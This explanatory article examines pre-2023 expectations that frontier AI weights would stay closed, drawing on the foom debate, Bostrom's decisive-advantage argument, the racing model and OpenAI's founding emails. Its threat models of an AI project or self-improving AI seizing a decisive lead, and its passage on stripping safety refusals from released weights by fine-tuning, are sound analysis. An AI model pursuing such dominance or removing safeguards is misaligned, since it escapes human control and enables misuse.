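# Pre-2023 expectations that leading AI labs would keep frontier weights closed

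## What releasing a model's weights means, and how old expectations can be scored

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service, if at all. Before 2023, many writers on catastrophic risks from advanced AI expected the strongest systems to stay closed, or assumed it while arguing about something else. The developers of the best models have since mostly kept them closed, but other well-funded companies, first Meta and later Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released the weights of models only months behind the best. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026.

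It is hard to tell whether the older writers predicted this, because the earlier ones seldom mentioned weights and often wrote about secrecy or openness in general. Much of their writing was also advice rather than prediction.

### What a developer hands over

Developers train a model by running it on a very large number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, explained in a 2024 report that weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Anyone with the weights, some fairly standard code and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the company that trained it.

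A research paper gives outsiders much less than released weights do, because a reader who wants the model still has to assemble the data, adapt the code and pay for the training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Published training code reduces the work but not the computing bill. Published training data lets outsiders look for biases and helps them build a similar model, though they still have to pay for it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, grouped the parts of a release in roughly this way: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it.

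A developer can publish any of these and hold back the others. Most companies that publish weights hold back the training code and data, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the common label "open source", which promises much more in software. In older texts, "openness" could cover more than weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2017, also included science, safety techniques and an organisation's goals. A prediction that AI laboratories would stop publishing papers therefore shouldn't be counted as a prediction about weights.

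A developer can also sell access to a model without releasing its weights. The user sends a request over the internet, the developer's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, to one published complete with data and code. Some closed models are fairly far along this scale. Customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5, meaning train it further on their own examples, without receiving the weights. The weights become available at the next level, where users can download the model and run it on their own machines, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of AI companies, likewise counted any release without weights as "closed", which that year included the flagship models of OpenAI,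 Google, Anthropic and Amazon, among others.

### What a recipient can and cannot do

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies that other people had downloaded.

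Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private machines and their owners can share them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse the release. This makes some expectations much easier to break than others. A company that keeps its weights closed has to make that decision again with every model, whereas one release by one company makes that level of capability permanently available to the public.

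A recipient can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a hosted service adds filters and monitoring. The filters and monitoring stay on the developer's computers when the developer releases the weights. The trained refusals are part of the weights, which the recipient can change. Fine-tuning on harmful examples will undo the refusals, and NTIA notes that customising a model this way typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data.

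This is partly a matter of degree, because users also trick closed models into giving answers they should refuse, and some protections in open-weight models hold up better than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which developers removed dangerous material from the training data. This blocked harmful fine-tuning about ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may have weakened some useful abilities. Still, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove, and no developer has shown otherwise for a model near the frontier.

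Publishing a model's weights spreads a fixed level of capability but does much less to spread the means of keeping up. Recipients avoid the cost of training that one model and get a good base for modified versions. A clearly better successor, however, needs a new round of training, with its own data, experiments and computing costs. NTIA cites an estimate that training costs for leading models double about every ten months. Even among companies whose whole business is AI, spending differs widely. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even running the largest open-weight models, let alone fine-tuning them, takes substantial computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced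 actors.

### Leader, follower, frontier and lag

The frontier is the capability of the best model that exists at a given date, open or closed. The leader is the developer of that model, and a follower is a well-funded developer behind the leader. Companies can move between these positions. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it.

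Suppose two invented companies, Aster and Birch, build models that are scored on a test where higher is better. On 1 March 2030 Aster starts selling access to a closed model that scores 60, more than any other model, which makes Aster the leader and 60 the frontier score. On 1 July Aster brings out a second closed model, which scores 70. On 1 September Birch, a follower, publishes the weights of a model that scores 60. It is the first open-weight model to reach that score, so the lag at 60 points is six months.

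yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a subtraction. If an open-weight model with score S appears on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, then

gap = D − T.

The formula measures how long ago closed models passed the open-weight model's current score, but not how far ahead they have moved since. In September, Birch is six months behind by the formula and ten points behind the frontier, and nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 70. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time an open-weight model will need to reach the current frontier. People who quote a lag nearly always mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast. The same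 commentator warns that a model may catch up in coding and remain behind elsewhere, so a lag applies only to the test used to measure it.

The lag is also hard to date. Outsiders count from the day they can first try a model. If Aster had its first model running privately on 1 December 2029, the true lag was nine months, but only Aster knew that. The end date is uncertain too, because downloadable weights are of little use to someone without the machines to run them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore dates access separately for each user. With a very large model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a user's effective access begins when they have the weights, the hardware and whatever else running it requires.

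### Forecasts, assumptions and recommendations

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) presents a method for judging old statements about AI. Its definition of a prediction covers any statement about future AI that events could prove false, including conditional ones of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Expectations about closed weights can mostly be judged using a coarser division into forecasts, assumptions and recommendations.

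A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with or without a probability. In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gave 70% confidence that the three top language-model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would on average become more closed in what they published than over the previous three years. Readers can score that forecast if they agree on how to measure "more closed". A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 70% forecast would score 0.09 if the developers became more closed and 0.49 if they did not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The forecast covers only the three named companies, so what Meta did should not count for or against it.

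An assumption supports an argument about something else. Commey's paper mathematically models whether withholding an AI system delays attackers more than defenders, and one of its assumptions is that a laboratory can commit to the release terms and timing it announces. If laboratories break such promises, the paper's results are unsupported in those cases, but Commey never forecast that laboratories would keep their word. The same applies to unstated assumptions. Someone who argues that the first project to build a very capable system will have a year to test it before anybody else has one is assuming that the weights will stay with that project for the year, even if the text never mentions release. Armstrong and colleagues think it legitimate to draw out premises an author was unaware of, provided the aim is to find where people really disagree. A reader can check whether the premise held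 and how much of the argument fails without it.

Recommendations are about what someone ought to do, so ignoring one does not make it wrong. Özcan and colleagues, for example, propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government not to restrict the publication of weights. Advice does usually imply a conditional forecast, that those who follow it will get the result they want. Armstrong and colleagues count plans as predictions for this reason, but the forecast can be tested only once somebody carries out the plan. A recommendation of secrecy is also weak evidence of whether its author expected secrecy, because people have less reason to urge a course they think everyone will take anyway.

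Armstrong and colleagues warn against stretching an opponent's claim or trimming a favourite's when scoring old predictions, and they find that an honest reading often leaves a weaker prediction than the original seemed to make. Some statements cannot be scored at all. When the software engineer Dan Luu assessed a group of well-known futurists, he found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to mark and most of Gerard O'Neill's too far in the future. The choice of predictions can also bias the results, since people remember the ones that came true. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to avoid this bias by commissioning a check of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose fame did not rest on having been right. With closed weights the bias may run the other way, because critics are apt to quote the statements that now look worst.

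### The four claims

The expectation that frontier weights would stay closed breaks down into four claims:

1. The leader claim: the developer of the best model will keep its weights closed.
2. The follower claim: no well-funded developer will deliberately release a model close to the best.
3. The motive claim: safety and security will be the main reasons for closing.
4. The lead claim: closure will let the leader stay far ahead.

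The leader claim is only about the best model. OpenAI published the weights of its speech model Whisper in 2022 and of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but it kept its strongest models closed, so neither release affects whether the claim is true.

In the follower claim, "deliberately" excludes theft and leaks, which writers on AI risk discussed often but which concern computer security more than business strategy. "Well-funded" excludes volunteers and most universities. "Close" is harder to apply because old texts rarely attach a number to it. On any ordinary reading, a lag of a few months is close and a lag of five years is not, but anything in between is debatable.

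The claim about motive is the hardest to find evidence for, because companies choose which reasons to give in public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* records that OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld most details of how it built GPT-4. Either reason alone could have been enough. Outsiders can only compare what a company says with what it does in cases where competition and safety would favor different decisions.

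The lead claim can't be scored by counting months alone, because whether a leader is "far ahead" depends on what it could do with the time. A six-month lead means more when models improve quickly. The lead claim can also be true or false independently of the follower claim. A leader could lose its lead without anyone publishing anything, if a rival secretly trained an equally good model. It could also keep its lead after a follower released a model, if that model was well behind the leader's own.

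Few authors before 2023 made all four claims. Some wrote only about the leading lab, and some rejected the motive claim because they expected labs to keep weights closed for commercial reasons. An author who never considered the follower labs left a gap in the argument, which is a different fault from predicting that none of them would release weights.

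## 2008 to 2014: secret projects and the decisive lead

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could pull so far ahead of the others that it would end up running the world. Large language models did not exist yet, so the two men discussed whether insights, designs and innovations, rather than weights, would pass from one project to another. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments they left for each other.

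Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI would improve itself within weeks or hours and become far smarter than anything else around. He called this "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score both men's predictions, quotes his definition, under which the increase is both fast and local to one AI. Hanson objected mainly to the idea that it would be local. He guessed that the whole economy might start doubling in a week to a month, but he expected many competitors to share in the growth.

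### Would AI projects share?

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and working hypertext in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

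He then listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead, including information leaks and shared standards. The more competitors learn about each other's efforts, he wrote, "the more the best will be copied", and common designs make leaked information easier to use. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added that competitors share more when they have similar values and when the prize doesn't all go to whoever finishes first. He therefore thought AI projects with different values were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

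Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether advances in AI would spread between projects, as they do in other technologies. Hanson asked "why would innovations discovered by a single AI not spread soon to the others". Yudkowsky replied that different projects had too little in common, and that "there is very little sharing of cognitive content even in ordinary AI". He added that even if AIs traded improvements, people couldn't install them in their own brains, so a group of AIs could keep up with each other and still leave humanity behind.

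The remark about cognitive content has held up poorly, since released weights are a very clear example of such content. Yudkowsky was more accurate about parts, because a developer still can't simply splice one model's weights into a model of a different design.

Yudkowsky's deeper argument concerned where a project's progress comes from. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor k was only 1.0006, yet the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each improvement in research brings. If a 50% gain in productivity leads to another 10% and then another 1%, the gains soon run out.

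Dependence on outsiders lowers k. Suppose a company produces 1% of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from the outside world. If it makes its own researchers 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Such a company can keep trade secrets and sell only its services, which Yudkowsky regarded as an ordinary business plan ("any company that doesn't sell its source code does so"). He didn't think this would let anyone break away, but he thought an AI that did its own research could, because it could stop relying on everyone else.

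The leading AI companies now operate much like this, selling access to their models without releasing the weights. In 2008 Yudkowsky treated that arrangement as a minor advantage, and he expected that the dangerous project would no longer need customers or suppliers.

Yudkowsky did consider publication once, in a scenario about uploads, which are human brains simulated on computers. Several states are racing to build them, and one succeeds a day before the rest. Its uploads run at 10,000 times human speed, so they do about a year's work in an hour, and they use that time to make themselves faster. Yudkowsky wrote that the leading team could "voluntarily publish the improved-upload protocols to the world", but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick for running uploads ten times faster still. He also allowed that all the competitors might trade everything they had and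 stay level. He didn't discuss what the second-place team might do with its own protocols, though it has much less to lose by publishing them.

Hanson worried that people would talk themselves into such a race. He wrote that anyone who sees a technology as a war concludes that "we must not share any of this tech with them", and rivals then have to do the same. He hoped firms would instead seek profits and let themselves become dependent on each other. He based this recommendation on how he thought most technologies had developed, and he asked for an argument that AI was different.

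Yudkowsky answered that sharing decides the outcome only when progress is moderately steep. If progress is smooth, no project gets far ahead, even when everyone is secretive. If it is somewhat steeper, a secretive leader pulls away by compounding its gains, while projects that share stay roughly level. He thought nanotechnology probably fit this middle case. He thought AI progress would be steeper still, so that one project would either make a decisive discovery whatever the others had shared, or leave the sharing arrangement and build up private advantages while still following what the others published. A closed developer can similarly learn from its rivals' open-weight models while keeping its own advances private.

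Nobody can score Yudkowsky's foom forecast yet, because he gave no date for it and no AI has pulled far ahead of its competitors within weeks. Hanson's expectation that competitors would stay fairly close has held up better so far. But he mostly had in mind leaks, copying and mutually useful deals, and a company releasing its model publicly for free doesn't quite fit any of those.

### The decisive lead in *Superintelligence*

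Nick Bostrom took up the same question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one chapter, he asks whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. KatjaGrace (2014) explained in *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group on the book, that the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one, and that this gap widens with a faster takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

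The faster capability grows, the more a given head start matters. Suppose, as a simplification, that a follower retraces the leader's path L months later and that capability doubles every d months. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lag, the leader is 19% ahead if capability doubles every two years, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. This is why, as Bostrom argued, a follower in an accelerating takeoff can begin its own takeoff before the leader has finished and still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

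Other factors change the lag itself. Followers catch up when ideas spread and they can copy what worked, and secrecy slows them down. Governments can regulate the leader or take its gains. A project that is far enough ahead may also stay ahead easily.

For a sense of normal lags Bostrom looked at earlier races, chiefly to build bombs and reach space, where leaders had been a few months to a few years ahead. Some familiar dates from those races show the spread:

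| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | about 4 years |
| Thermonuclear test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | about 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | about 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | about 10 months |

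If takeoff lasts days or weeks, any of these lags would let the leader finish before the follower had started. If it lasts decades, several projects would go through it together, although AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* later challenged the idea that a gradual takeoff rules out a decisive lead. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, which is quite ordinary compared with these lags.

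Bombs and rockets are a poor guide to how easily AI could be copied, however. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium. Larks, a member of KatjaGrace's reading group, pointed out that a country leaving a joint nuclear project would need its own reactors, whereas a country leaving a joint AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

Larks also questioned Bostrom's claim that a project closely watching its rival would still need months to change its own approach. He asked why a project with its rival's code couldn't just run it. Another reader replied that the passage didn't seem to mention access to code, and Larks conceded that he had inferred it from the phrase "closely monitor". The distinction matters because learning how the leader built its model takes much longer than running the finished model, and Bostrom's factors were mostly about the slower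 process.

He expected governments to take an interest in secrecy too. A state that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the projects involved or take control of them. Large projects would be easy to watch, but a small one designed to be secret from the outset would be hard to find, and it might succeed if open resources already contained enough insights for a small team to add the last pieces. Carl Shulman, a guest author in the 2008 debate, had gone further and thought any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would very probably nationalise a company with such a lead. In these scenarios governments keep the technology for themselves, and none wants its companies to give it away.

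Paul Christiano made the best objection in the reading group, in a dissent included in KatjaGrace's post. He wrote that a small group with a new technology will usually "sell or lease their technology to society at large first", because it is worth more when more people use it. War is an exception, since selling may strengthen an enemy, but even then allies share. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

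KatjaGrace had similar doubts. She suggested that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to try to seize power alone, and that an AI company might sell versions of its system to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. Both saw that commerce could spread AI widely, but in both accounts the developer is paid for it.

### The race to the precipice

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all considered what happens if one project gains a very large lead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave a reason to fear a small lead. *AI and Society* published the article in 2016, and Bostrom also described its model in *Superintelligence*.

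In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

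*Superintelligence 28*, a later post on Bostrom's account of the model, raised the question of why anyone would take precautions that only slowed them down. The 2013 equations resolve this because precautions in the model lower a team's chance of winning but raise the chance that the prize is worth having. How teams balance the two depends on what they know.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety. Giving up a sliver of safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting se/μ equal to 1/n gives

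s = μ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, the same reasoning gives

s = x/(en − e + 1),

so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It won't bother if that is worth no more to it than the leader's victory, s(1 − e). The leader can therefore afford safety of up to

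s = Δ/e,

again with a maximum of 1.

In one example, two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1. The leader has capability 0.9 and the follower 0.5, and both know the gap is 0.4. The leader chooses safety 0.4, which lowers its score to 0.5. The follower could match that only by dropping its safety to zero, which guarantees a disaster if it wins, so it has no reason to try. The leader therefore wins, with a 60% risk of disaster.

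If the follower improves to 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1. If the leader stayed at safety 0.4, the follower could choose 0.29, score 0.51 and win with a 29% chance of avoiding disaster, which it prefers to losing. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.1 to prevent this. It still wins, but the risk of disaster rises to 90%.

The leader's safety in this example under each level of information is:

| What each team knows | Formula | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.1 |
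|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The leader reacts to the follower's progress only when it can see that progress. With these settings, the risk of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, is 50% when teams know nothing and 67% in each of the other two cases. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that more information could make the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams and full information, the average risk rises to 83%, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

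This race model gives only limited support to the case against releasing weights. Publishing the weights of an AI system near the frontier might bring more teams into the race, and it lets everyone measure how good the developer is. But "capability" in the model means the ability to build the decisive system first, and another developer's weights provide only part of that. The model also assumes a single prize, whereas real companies earn money from second-best products and can fall a few months behind without losing everything.

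Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest encouraging teams to share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and they list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. In their formula, lower enmity counteracts the effect of a narrower gap. If sharing shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, enmity has to fall from 1 to 0.25 to keep the leader's safety at 0.4. They don't work out this trade-off, and a rival that publishes a model to take the leader's customers may not reduce enmity at all.

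### What the authors assumed about release

In these works, competitors get technology mainly by copying it, stealing it, buying it or receiving it as part of a deal. A team in the race model can choose how careful to be but cannot choose to publish, and the contest ends with the first AI, so there is never a second-best system to release. Bostrom's chapter, as KatjaGrace summarizes it, covers the spread of ideas and the use of open resources, but not a well-funded follower that deliberately releases its own system. Bostrom treated openness as a subject in itself only later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which considers several forms of it.

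Yudkowsky came closest to discussing outsiders giving something away in an aside about nanotechnology. He wrote that the first group with self-replicating robots would still lack weapons unless the rest of the world had already published open-source weapon designs, in which case the sharing would help the leader.

The follower claim was therefore an unstated assumption for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and how much their argument is weakened if it is false depends on takeoff speed. Suppose the leader needs three weeks to go from human-level AI to a decisive advantage. A rival's open-weight model that is four months behind won't stop it, and their argument still holds. If the transition takes five years, the same model puts many governments and companies within months of the leader, and someone arguing for a decisive lead has to explain why they can't use the model to resist or catch up. Hanson's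 argument doesn't need the assumption, because he never expected one project to keep its innovations to itself.

These authors also gave little attention to the motive claim. The teams in the race model care about winning, and Yudkowsky's leader has reason to keep its protocols private because it can't trust its partners. *Racing to the Precipice* does give safety as a reason for secrecy. It suggests encouraging teams to keep private knowledge secret where capability or enmity is high, but it offers this as advice rather than a prediction, and notes that such secrecy could make it harder for the teams to trust each other.

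## 2015 to 2017: OpenAI's promise of openness and Bostrom's analysis

The 2013 race model let teams choose how careful to be but not whether to publish. On 11 December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a laboratory that intended to publish its work. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company whose donors had committed $1 billion, although it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions.

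The announcement didn't mention weights, and it encouraged researchers to publish without requiring them to. Altman went much further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", and he promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. His forecast was wrong, since OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed.

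### The case for giving AI to everyone

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email later became public and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Levy asked Altman and Musk whether free AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid that a single AI, far more powerful than anything else, would go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands. Musk said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", a remark Bostrom later quoted.

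This argument works only if the AIs stay roughly equal in power and people can control them. The other AIs can't restrain one that improves much faster than they do, and the number of people who own an AI makes little difference if nobody can control them.

The founders privately planned exceptions to openness from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman proposed that they keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November Altman suggested a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's website also hinted at exceptions. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quoted the site as promising to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page no longer has the word "safely" in that sentence.

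The founders also had a practical reason to promise openness. OpenAI was behind richer laboratories in 2015 and had to compete with them for staff. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wrote in November that the announcement should above all appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". On launch day Musk warned the new team that it was "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by its rivals.

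### Alexander's objection

Alexander replied six days after the launch with a story about the atomic bomb. In the story, set in the 1920s, members of the elite fear that one country will monopolise nuclear weapons. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but a slight mistake in building it will destroy a hemisphere. The elites post instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

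Alexander thought the founders should worry about Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish building AI first, rather than Dr. Evil. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race against Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good puts his designs on the internet while he is still testing, the most careless person in the world can decide when to run them. Dr. Amoral can download them, run them on his own supercomputer and finish first anyway.

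Alexander stated the two conditions on which the argument depends. The first is a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in ability. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved a famous mathematical conjecture by 1 February. The second is that AI is hard to control, so tests on the cow-level system may not show how its much smarter successor will behave. He accepted that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable, because many people would then have AIs of similar strength and the remaining worry would be who owned them.

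He then asked what the founders were trying to prevent. He noted that Microsoft had once dominated personal computing and then lost that dominance to competitors, and that governments could break up or regulate an AI monopoly. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, he argued, but publishing is most dangerous in such a hard takeoff. This argument leaves out a lot of middle ground. A company might build up a great deal of power over several years while the government hesitated, and a government that wanted to use AI to stay in power would not want to regulate such use away.

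In arguing against fears of monopoly, Alexander also pointed out that several groups were already competing to give people extremely complex programs for free. He took this as a reason not to worry about access to AI, but didn't ask whether the same competition would lead companies to give away AI itself, and the Dr. Amoral in his account uses what others publish without publishing anything.

Bill Hibbard, who had called for open-source AI in an article and petition, replied to Alexander. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, few careless people could use a published design, although those who could would be governments and large companies.

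Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposed a compromise in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She accepted that releasing all the code needed to run a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might copy itself across the internet. But she thought releasing no code was impractical, since researchers need to share some to win recognition and let others check their results. She suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's goals and withholding the code that works out how to achieve them. Her list of technical information that a developer might share included papers, data and source code, but not weights.

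### Sutskever's reply

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI wouldn't automatically make it safe and might make it more dangerous. The archive hides the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails, in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identified him as Demis Hassabis. Hassabis headed DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the rival that worried Musk most.

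Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied. He summarised, without disputing it, Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff is coming and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was definitely right for now, he added, and possibly for some time, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

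OpenAI was prepared to tell the press much the same. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In 2018, OpenAI included a similar expectation in its public Charter.

Sutskever's email contains one of the clearest early statements of the leader claim, and he got the direction right. It is less impressive as a forecast because he was describing what his own organisation would do, which he could influence, and because he was writing about "the science" rather than weights. He gave safety as the future reason for closing and hiring as the present reason for openness, so even in 2016 the motive claim was only half of OpenAI's thinking. He also didn't consider what would happen if OpenAI closed and a rival used openness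 to recruit, as OpenAI was then doing.

The email became public because Musk sued. OpenAI (2024) quoted it to show that Musk had understood that the company's mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can do). In the post's main text, the quotation ends just before the remark about recruitment. When the case came to trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

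The private emails support OpenAI's lawyer, but Altman's public statement to Levy sounds much like such a promise. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims without ruling on their merits, so the verdict didn't settle the matter.

### What Bostrom meant by openness

Bostrom gave the subject its first academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, released as a technical report in 2016 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He asked whether somewhat more openness would be good or bad for the world in the long run. In the report, he thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's two other founders, among others, for comments.

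Unless he specified otherwise, Bostrom used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and platforms and publishing freely about algorithms, scientific insights and ideas. He discussed data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, but never singled out trained weights. He also stressed that openness comes in many kinds and degrees, and imagined a laboratory so open that it left its webcams and microphones on for outsiders to follow its meetings.

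The omission was natural at the time, because ideas and code were what laboratories visibly shared. Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with code, and that all four companies had released their machine-learning platforms as open source. He thought most of the leading developers were already highly open.

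Bostrom's arguments about code and ideas apply only partly to weights, because weights give the recipient a finished model but not the means of building a better one.

### Why openness tightens the race

Bostrom judged openness in the long term by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, narrowing the gap between competitors or involving more outsiders.

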